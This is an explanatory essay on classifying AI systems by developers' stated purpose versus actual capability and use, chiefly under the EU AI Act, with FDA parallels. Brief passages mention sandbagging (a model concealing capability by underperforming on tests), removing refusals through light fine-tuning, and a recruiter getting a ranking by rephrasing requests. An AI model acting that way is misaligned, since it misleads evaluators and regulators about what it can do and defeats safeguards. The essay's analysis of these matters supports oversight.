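# Classifying AI Systems by What They Do or by What Their Developers Say

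## What can an AI system be classified by?

Laws, audits and company safety policies sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems into classes, and a system's class determines what its makers and users have to do. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has four tiers, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) draws as a pyramid: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that only have to meet transparency rules, and everything else, which the Act does not regulate. Whoever classifies a system can go by what its developer says about it or by evidence of what it does, and the resulting classes can differ.

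Suppose a software company sells businesses a chatbot as a "writing assistant". Its name and terms of service mention only writing, but the sales brochure offers help with "any document your office handles". One customer, with 400 applicants for a job, uploads all the CVs and the job description and tells the chatbot to score each applicant out of ten. A recruiter interviews the ten highest scorers and never opens the other CVs. The system can be classified by at least four criteria, which put different duties on different people.

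### Four answers for one chatbot

The quickest way to classify a system is by its self-description, meaning whatever its developer or deployer says it is or is for, in labels, terms of service, marketing or technical documents. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, here the hiring firm. Going by its name, the product is a writing assistant. Help with writing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the vendor would have few obligations beyond the transparency duties for chatbots mentioned in the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

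Intended purpose, a more formal idea, is the use a provider means a system to have, judged by the materials the law admits as evidence. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, list these materials as instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation, so a system's brochure counts as well as its name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use. A loosely worded brochure could therefore oblige the provider to assess the product's conformity before selling it, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after sale.

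Capability is what a system can do when someone competently prompts, equips or trains it. The firm has found that the chatbot can rank applicants. It can probably also translate a contract and explain a tax form, so capability alone classifies it only as a general-purpose tool. The duties that the Act bases on capability apply mainly to the general-purpose AI model inside the chatbot, rather than to the chatbot itself. Such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, however its developer brings it to market. Those duties fall on the company that trained the model, which may not know of the hiring firm.

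Actual use is what people do with a system once they have it, which in this example is ranking job applicants. The European Commission's draft examples for employment class a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22*, the firm, as the deployer of a high-risk system, may owe rejected applicants an explanation of the part the system played. If all the vendor's documents had limited the system to writing, the firm could even become the provider. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, and the original vendor stops being the provider of that system. These high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027.

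It is not settled how easily a customer ends up in that position. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose and may therefore assume the provider's obligations. But Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* says that general office tools generally do not become high-risk when managers use them around hiring decisions, though the law is not clear-cut. The tools it discusses do things like drafting job adverts and annual reviews, not scoring 400 people, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Still, it is uncertain whether typing a prompt "modifies" an intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The difficulty is greatest for general-purpose products, whose purpose can be harder to discern, as CERRE's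 *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) observes.

Even a close look at the software is not always enough to classify an AI system. In the Commission's employment examples, a system that an employment agency uses to match candidates to vacancies is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker, who alone sees the results, is not. Although both compare a person's skills with a job description, they differ in who acts on the output and whose prospects depend on it.

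### Models, systems and tendencies

The chatbot and the model inside it need to be classified separately. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and found the boundary between the two ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system, in their definition, is the model plus other components, at minimum an interface for inputs and outputs, and often tools, standing instructions and safety filters.

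Courts and regulators have already had to deal with this boundary. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew the material out. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued in its defence that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of facial data. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law.

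The boundary also affects what a claim about capability means, so the claim is incomplete unless it specifies whether it is about the model or the whole system. Giving a model a browser lets it look up an applicant's social media posts, which it can't do without internet access. Adding a filter leaves the system able to do less than the model alone.

A system can also gain capabilities as people's interests change. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper in ontology (the study of what kinds of things there are), defines a capability as a disposition in whose realisation some organism or group has or had an interest. A screwdriver's disposition to lever open paint cans becomes a capability once people have an interest in using it that way. On this view, the chatbot could gain a capability without any change to its code because recruiters began to want rankings. A vendor's list of a product's capabilities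 at launch therefore includes only those that someone has cared about so far.

A system can also be classified by its propensities, meaning what it tends to do under ordinary conditions, as opposed to what it can do. Suppose a recruiter pastes five CVs into a chatbot and asks for a summary of each. Even if the chatbot can rank the candidates, someone would have to watch it handle ordinary requests to find out whether it tends to add a ranking unasked.

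The two also behave differently as quantities. More capability never hurts performance on a task, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong: an assistant can be too cautious to be useful or too bold to be safe. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) turns this into a formula. The chance of success on a task is the product of two S-shaped curves,

σ(a₁(θ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(b₂ − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, a₁ and a₂ set how sharply success falls away at each limit, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Success is likely only while θ sits between the limits. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the right-hand factor becomes 1 and the usual curve for capability remains, rising and never coming down. So a safety policy can set a single ceiling for a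 dangerous capability, but for a propensity it may need to specify a range. The formula is only as good as its inputs, and in the paper's tests a language model, GPT-4.1, rated the tasks on a scale from −3 to +3.

### Two senses of "function"

People who distrust labels often say that regulators should classify a system by its function instead. Philosophers have two accounts of function, and the chatbot has a different function under each.

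Larry Wright proposed the older account of function in 1973. *Functional explanation* restates it as the claim that the function of an item is F if the item is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of its being there. On this account, a thing's function depends on its history, either what someone made it for or what process selected it. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the following twenty years' work as refinement of Wright's idea. In one awkward case for the account, a pebble in a stream props up a rock, and without the rock the current would wash the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, so by Wright's formula its function is to prop up the rock, which seems wrong.

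In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) defines a component's function without asking why the component is there. For Cummins, a component has a function relative to an explanation of something the larger system can do. It functions as an F if it can F in that system and a good explanation of the system's ability relies in part on that capability. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise doesn't help explain circulation. In the hiring firm, the larger system is the recruitment process, which can narrow 400 applications to ten interviews. Any explanation of how it does that must mention the chatbot's scores, so the chatbot's function there is to rank applicants, whatever it is called.

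Cummins also distinguishes function from capability. Something may be able to pump without ever functioning as a pump. Most general chatbots could rank applicants, but that is their function only in some offices.

Intended purpose resembles function in Wright's sense, since both concern the reason a thing exists. But Wright's formula depends on the true causal history, while the AI Act relies on the provider's documents. The reason also depends on whose decision is being explained. The vendor built the chatbot because it writes text, while the firm keeps it in the recruitment office because it ranks applicants. Article 25 addresses this by allowing the firm to become a provider with its own intended purpose.

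Actual use is closer to Cummins's account of function, which grants that standard use may give a function to something nobody designed for it, such as a stone that people use to sharpen knives. The test in the Commission's draft guidelines, whether a tool "materially influences" a decision about a person, is also closer to his account. DLA Piper reports that when an employer combines several tools, the assessment has to consider whether they shape the outcome together, even if each looks limited on its own. Capability supplies the disposition that Cummins's definition requires, but not the larger process that relies on it. Self-description matches neither account, because a label is at most evidence of a function. In both the ordinary sense and Cummins's, a system's function is what it does in the setting where it operates. In 1975, he listed complex computers among the things whose real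 and intended functions might well differ.

### Relabelling and real change

Relabelling means changing a system's description, and so its class, without a matching change in what the system does. It takes several forms, here with invented examples:

- Renaming a capability: a vendor whose software infers workers' emotions from their faces sells it as "engagement analytics".
- Narrowing the stated purpose: the writing assistant's terms of service gain a line forbidding its use in hiring, while the sales team goes on demonstrating it to recruiters.
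- Renaming the release status: a developer calls a model a "research preview" although thousands of customers pay for it, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research and prototype models that are not yet on the market.
- Redesigning to just under a threshold, meaning a measured value at which a rule begins to apply: a developer trains a model with slightly less computing power than the amount that brings extra duties.
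- Reporting a weak test: a laboratory tests a model without the tools that customers will give it, and publishes the low score.

A weak test result may come from an honest failure of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full capability. It may also come from sandbagging, where a model or its developer conceals a capability by underperforming.

Redesign is the hard case because the system has changed, though not always in a way that affects its risk. Training compute is a proxy for capability, used because it is easier to measure. If a developer changes a model's class by using one per cent less compute, but the model can still do everything it otherwise could have done, the risk is the same. A product that has changed in the relevant respect should get a new class. If the vendor blocks CV uploads, makes the chatbot refuse to score people and rewrites the brochure to match,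 it should have lighter duties, even if that was its only reason for making the changes.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that an updated AI system is still the same system if it keeps its intended function, the set of requirements it has to meet (accuracy, fairness, explainability and so on), and the level at which it meets them. Ferrario applies this test to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, and insists that it is the same system. By Ferrario's test it is not, unless the provider had committed to those changes in advance and the system stayed as trustworthy overall. Keeping the old description after a system has changed can mislead a regulator just as badly as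 relabelling an unchanged one.

The test is weaker against relabelling itself. It starts from intended function, so a vendor can create a formally new system by rewriting the intended purpose, without changing the code. Ferrario recommends that providers report intended purpose in more precise and testable terms, which would help if someone then checked the systems against those terms.

### Covering too much or too little

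A rule is over-inclusive if it covers systems it shouldn't, and under-inclusive if it misses systems it should cover. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) gives an example of each. In 2017, New York City created a task force on the city's automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the task force's definition might include spreadsheet formulas, and by the end of its eighteen months the group was trying only to work out which systems should be subject to oversight. In 2020, UK regulators used an algorithm to determine school grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm used decades-old statistical methods, so a rule limited to complex modern AI would have missed it, even though it showed the same kinds of bias as those systems and senior civil servants resigned after the resulting controversy. O'Shaughnessy recommends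 that regulators start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where a harm is unique to complex algorithms.

The basis for classification affects whether a rule covers too many systems or too few. Most general chatbots can rank applicants, so a hiring rule based on capability would burden all of those, including the ones used only to correct punctuation. A rule based on self-description would miss the firm with the 400 CVs. A rule based on intended purpose can fail both ways. It may cover a vendor whose brochure carelessly mentions hiring, even if no customer uses the product for that, and it may miss a use that no document mentions. Actual use corresponds most closely to the harm, but evidence of it exists only after the system is in use, and customers hold that evidence, so the vendor and the regulator may be unable to see it. A regulator who wants to act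 before the firm rejects its first applicant has to rely on documents and tests.

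## When does the EU AI Act accept a developer's stated purpose?

According to the European Parliament's summary, how strictly the AI Act treats a system depends on how risky it is, while the rules for a general-purpose model depend on what it can do. In practice, a system's class depends mostly on what its provider has written about it, as long as the provider's documents are consistent. The provider's account of a model's purpose makes little difference, because a model's class depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it.

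### Which documents count

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use." The article lists instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation as evidence of that purpose, and the provider controls all of them. If the vendor's engineers privately expected recruiters to buy the writing assistant, that expectation counts as evidence only if someone put it in a document or a public statement.

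In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission reads the list in Article 3(12) broadly to include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the article doesn't name. A vendor can therefore cite a ban on hiring uses in its terms of service, and a regulator a contract that promises a recruitment agency a shortlist. The Commission also wants providers to describe unambiguously what the system can do and every context they intend it for.

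Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could have expected. Such misuse doesn't make a system high-risk, but the provider of a system that is already high-risk has to assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse along with those of normal use. If a recruiter uses the chatbot to rank 400 applicants, that is misuse when the vendor's documents limit the chatbot to writing, but intended use when they offer it for hiring.

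### Two routes to the high-risk class

Article 6 sets out two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI system must be a safety component of such a product, or the product itself, and those laws must require the product to have a conformity assessment by an outside body.

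In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote part of this route. A component now qualifies as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intends. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of things like convenience, user assistance or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A lift's door controller would therefore qualify if a fault could close the doors on a passenger, even if the manufacturer called it a "convenience feature".

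Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows official technical standards check its own product instead of paying an outside body. Some companies hoped that choosing this option would also take their product out of the high-risk class. According to William Fry, an Irish law firm, the system remains high-risk under the draft guidelines, though the Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer can still do its own checks where the product law allows it. The Omnibus does remove products from the high-risk class if they need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

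The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. William Fry treats the provider's stated purpose as the main basis for classification here.

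Freshfields summarises the same guidelines under the heading "classification turns on function not form". The two readings are compatible, because Freshfields explains the principle by quoting the definition of intended purpose. "Function" here therefore means the use that the provider's documents describe, which may differ from what the system does in a customer's office.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a tool that ranks job candidates stays high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because human involvement can't change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. Such involvement counts only towards complying with the high-risk rules. A vendor therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification by renaming the tool "decision support".

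### The exemption that providers assess for themselves

A system in an Annex III area can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the tone of a rejection letter.
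- It detects patterns in past decisions, for instance that one recruiter scored candidates unusually harshly, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the applications.

However, a system that falls under Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance at work. Scoring applicants out of ten from their CVs is almost certainly profiling.

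The provider decides whether its system meets a condition, and no authority has to approve the decision before the system goes on sale. The provider must document its assessment beforehand, enter the system in an EU database and give national authorities the assessment if they request it. An authority that suspects a mistake can examine the system, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

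In 2026 the European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register but shortened the entry, reasoning that this would cut costs without weakening protection. The Omnibus deletes points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which lists what a self-exempted provider must submit. In the 2024 text, point 7 was a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and point 9 listed the member states where it was available. The provider must still describe the intended purpose and name the Article 6(3) condition it relies on. A journalist or a rejected applicant will be able to find out that a vendor claims its system does only "preparatory" work, but won't see the vendor's reasons, which an outsider could have compared with the product to detect relabelling. National authorities can still see the full assessments, but they have to know which ones to ask for.

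The draft guidelines also limit what a provider can gain by splitting a product into parts. Suppose the vendor sells three modules: one extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and a third sorts the results. Although each might look like a procedural or preparatory task, the Commission would assess them together, and they would lose the exemption if the combination influenced key aspects of the hiring decision. It would apply the same principle to AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

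### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, broadly presented systems are high-risk unless their providers consistently limit their use. The European Commission would apply this rule "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use. The exclusion fails if the provider's overall presentation, examples or positioning of the product effectively allows for or promotes that use. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

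DLA Piper (2026) calls the result effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks the standard for escaping it may be high. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public administration. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, points out that the result changes some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants.

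Suppose the writing assistant's vendor adds a line to its terms of service: "Customers may not use this product for recruitment." The vendor's website also has a page promising recruiters that they can "get from 400 CVs to a shortlist in minutes". The product would be classified as follows.

The chatbot is an AI system and isn't part of a regulated product, so it can be high-risk only under Annex III. The page for recruiters is sales material, which counts as evidence of intended purpose under Article 3(12), and it describes selecting job candidates, a use Annex III covers. The Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply because the advertised use involves profiling. The line in the terms of service contradicts the sales page and would have no effect under paragraph 12. The chatbot is therefore high-risk, and the vendor has the provider's duties. An authority could probably reach that result from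 the Act alone, since the vendor's sales page specifies the use.

Paragraph 12 makes more difference when nobody mentions recruiters. The table gives the likely result for four versions of the vendor's materials.

| The vendor's materials | Likely class under the draft | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The terms forbid hiring uses, and a sales page offers shortlisting to recruiters | High-risk | The vendor |
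| No exclusion anywhere, and the brochure offers help with "any document your office handles" | High-risk | The vendor |
| The terms forbid hiring uses, and the same general brochure doesn't mention hiring | Probably high-risk, though the vendor could contest it | Probably the vendor |
| Every document rules out hiring uses, but the chatbot still scores applicants on request | Not high-risk as sold | The hiring firm, if its use counts as changing the purpose |

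In the third version, the vendor could argue that it never promoted the system for hiring. An authority could answer that CVs are among the documents offices handle, and that a limit stated only in the terms of service isn't consistent.

The fourth version exposes a weakness in paragraph 12, which requires the provider to describe the software's limits but doesn't require the software to enforce them. A regulator applying the paragraph would compare the brochure with the terms of service but wouldn't have to test the chatbot. The regulator could catch a vendor that tells lawyers and customers different things, but a vendor that gives everyone the same inaccurate description could pass.

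### When a customer changes the purpose

In the fourth version, responsibility may move to the hiring firm under Article 25, whose rule on changes of intended purpose expressly includes general-purpose systems. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party also takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk.

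The original vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate with the new provider. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council specified that this includes providing, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. They also allowed fines for breaching this duty.

A vendor doesn't have to cooperate or hand over documentation if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A written exclusion can therefore both keep the vendor's product out of the high-risk class and excuse the vendor from helping a customer that uses the product for hiring anyway. The firm with the 400 CVs might then have to complete a conformity assessment for a chatbot whose workings it can't inspect. A separate rule requires suppliers to a high-risk system's provider to agree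 in writing what information and access they will give, but a vendor that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign.

CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* describes a submission from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. CDT Europe wants the Commission to specify when a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose becomes responsible as a provider. It also thinks several of the draft's exclusions rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III, including those for educational assessment, welfare administration and migration management.

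### Has paragraph 12 survived?

The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted final guidelines as of early December 2026, so paragraph 12 is still a proposal. It published the draft on 19 May. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, it extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need well-documented reasons.

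When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups were concerned the draft would cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. BSA (2026), a software trade association, had called that month for greater legal certainty and clearer guidance on general-purpose systems. By September its criticism was much stronger. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA objects that the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider fails to prevent any potential high-risk use downstream. It also objects to classifying a system as high-risk because someone else in the supply chain combines it with high-risk tools. BSA argues that changes this fundamental don't belong in secondary guidance.

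In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas replies to the industry argument. He represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Act's Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside expertise. As he describes it, the argument is that a general model can do almost anything, so if being able to do a high-risk task makes a model high-risk, nearly every general model would qualify and the Act's separate category for such models would collapse. He calls this a straw man. Paragraph 12 applies to a provider that presents its system as able to do anything and doesn't really limit it. Such a provider can comply with the rules for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that excludes those uses. He also doubts that excluding them is technically impossible, since the large developers already train their models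 to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons.

The text supports abeldantas on the main point, because capability alone doesn't trigger paragraph 12. BSA's word "prevented" is also too strong for a paragraph that requires consistent descriptions. But that requirement also weakens the reply, which rests on the assumption that a provider has to block a use in the software. Refusing to score job applicants is also less clear-cut than refusing to explain bomb-making, because a recruiter can ask for summaries of five CVs, then the main weaknesses of each, and end up with a ranking without using the word "ranking".

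BSA's point about secondary guidance is stronger. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has specified, and a brochure that offers help with everything can reasonably be read as specifying hiring too. It is harder to find a specified use in a document that doesn't mention it, and by reading one in, the Commission would add a default rule that the definition doesn't state. If a court accepted paragraph 12, the easiest response for many vendors would be to print the same exclusions on every page. This would make their documents consistent and shift more responsibility to customers, without changing what any chatbot does.

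### When the rules begin to apply

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July, with entry into force three days later. The main dates in the regulation are these:

| Date | What applies |
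|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if the systems were already on the market |

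The Omnibus moves machinery to the group of products that the AI Act governs mostly through sectoral law, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date, except those intended for public authorities, stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified that selling or putting into service a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. This is easier to apply to a lift than to a chatbot that its vendor updates every few weeks, and how long such a chatbot stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

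### A ban that looks beyond intended purpose

Providers can't avoid the EU's new ban on sexual imagery, which took effect on 2 December 2026, through how they describe their systems. The ban covers a provider if generating the material is the system's intended purpose. It also covers a provider, whatever the stated purpose, if the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

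An app described as a "virtual fitting room" would be illegal under the second test if users could easily make it undress people in photographs and the provider had done little to stop them. The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Usage restrictions are also listed, but the safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or others report.

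For deployers, the ban still depends on purpose. It covers a business or public body that uses a system in order to make such material, but not one that uses the same poorly protected system for lawful images.

Under Article 5, which contains the Act's bans, foreseeable misuse can make the system itself illegal to sell, a role it doesn't have in the high-risk test. If the EU had written the hiring rules this way, the vendor in the fourth row of the earlier table would have had to stop its chatbot from scoring applicants, or at least seriously try to. This stricter test takes more work, since someone has to establish what a system can be made to do and whether the safeguards are good enough. Legislators accepted that burden for a narrow category of severe harm, but extending the test to all eight areas of Annex III would take much more work.

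### Models: classification by computation and capability

The rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, rely even less on stated purpose. Generality has no obvious unit, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) during training. A model above that threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

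A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with ten times as much computation can fall outside the category if all it does is transcribe speech.

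Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold. With the same 17 trillion tokens, a model would need about 100 billion parameters to reach this threshold. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

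The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class. Since the exception depends on the model's characteristics, "we sell it only as a writing assistant" would be a weak argument for a model that could also find security flaws in software. Poor results on demanding tests would be a stronger argument, provided that the testers had made a proper effort to get good results.

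A developer that stops just below the line, at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, avoids the presumption but not necessarily the class. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used for training
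- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

None of the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Omnibus left unchanged, concerns what the provider says the model is for. Two of them measure how widely people have adopted the model, so the Act doesn't rely on capability alone even for models.

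Classifying systems by computation instead of stated purpose still relies on the developer's word, because the developer usually supplies the figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results. abeldantas has the same worry about the systemic-risk class. Still, an investigator could check a computation figure against hardware, electricity and spending records, which isn't possible for many claims about what a company intended.

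### When does a modified model become a new one?

Companies often train existing models further. The Commission's 2025 guidelines again use computation to determine whether the result is a new model with a new provider. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the extra training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the extra training would have to take more than 10²⁵.

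Few companies that adapt a model will come close to that amount, but smaller modifications can still greatly change how a model behaves. For example, a short period of additional training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, yet it counts as almost no change by the Commission's measure.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, has instead proposed treating a modified model as new when its behaviour has changed enough. This would require testing the original and modified versions on the same tasks, measuring how far they differ and deciding how large a difference makes a new model. Unlike Ferrario's test for updated systems, this approach doesn't start from the intended function, so whether a model counts as new wouldn't depend on whether the provider had rewritten its documents.

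The proposal would detect the removal of refusals only if the tests included dangerous requests, not just mathematics and translation. Language models' behaviour also varies from one run to the next, so the cut-off has to be high enough to exclude that variation but low enough to catch a real change. A company can calculate its extra computation in an afternoon, whereas comparing behaviour requires tests that have to be designed, run and kept up to date. The Commission's guidelines still use the one-third rule, and computation could remain useful as a first filter even if the Commission adopted the behavioural test.

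## How do health and chatbot laws look past a product's name?

For most AI systems, the EU judges a provider's intent by what the provider has written. American medical-device law also depends on intent, but the regulator can prove it with evidence other than the maker's written statements. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this test to a fitness band that estimates blood pressure. A California law on companion chatbots depends mainly on what a product can do and less on what its maker intends.

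### How the FDA proves intent

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or functions. Since 2016 the Act has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Because a device may need the FDA's permission before it goes on sale, companies have a reason to call their health apps "wellness" products.

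eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the federal rule on proving intent, refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what these people say or write, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. If a seller knows that people use the product for something that neither the label nor the advertising mentions, that can also count against the seller. Under a similar rule for hiring software, a vendor whose documents all excluded recruitment could still be in trouble for knowing that its customers scored applicants with it.

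The present wording dates from August 2021 and took the FDA six years to settle. A 2017 version never took effect, partly because it kept a "knowledge provision", under which a manufacturer that knew of an unlabelled use had to supply labelling for it. The final rule dropped that provision and added design and composition to the list of evidence. It also says the FDA won't treat a firm with an authorised device as intending a new use solely because the firm knows that health professionals use the device that way. This protection doesn't help a company that sells an unauthorised product directly to consumers. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) calls the final rule a modest improvement.

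One commenter on the rule argued that only promotional claims should count. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (2021) that sellers could then escape regulation by leaving claims out or printing false ones. It cited a 2000 dissent in which four Supreme Court justices pointed out that the Act uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case left the question open, but lower courts have mostly agreed with the FDA. In 1985 an appeals court treated products labelled "incense" and "not for drug use" as drugs because the overall circumstances showed that the vendor meant them as cocaine substitutes. In a 2001 case about balloons of laughing gas sold outside a rock concert, the judge thought the lack of any label might strengthen the government's case, since the buyers already knew what the balloons were for.

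The agency has also used a seller's edits as evidence of the intention they were supposed to hide. One of the letters it cites relied partly on a pattern of changes in which an importer deleted references to the amount of a psychoactive ingredient from its website.

A seller's claims matter most when the product has little effect. In a 1963 case, honey legally counted as a drug because its seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases. But the FDA points out that a product that affects the body can be regulated even if its seller makes no claims.

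### The dispute over Whoop's blood-pressure feature

Whoop sells a screenless fitness band with a subscription. In 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates users' systolic and diastolic pressure (the pressure when the heart beats and when it rests) each morning. According to Whoop, users calibrate the feature once with an ordinary cuff, and the band then bases its estimates on heart rate, variation in heart rate, and blood-flow patterns during sleep. The company trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members.

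In its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July, the FDA told Whoop that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. The agency argued mainly that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller calls it. It had already cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices even though their labelling didn't mention those conditions. It made no difference to the FDA that Whoop's feature gave a daily range and midpoint instead of a live reading.

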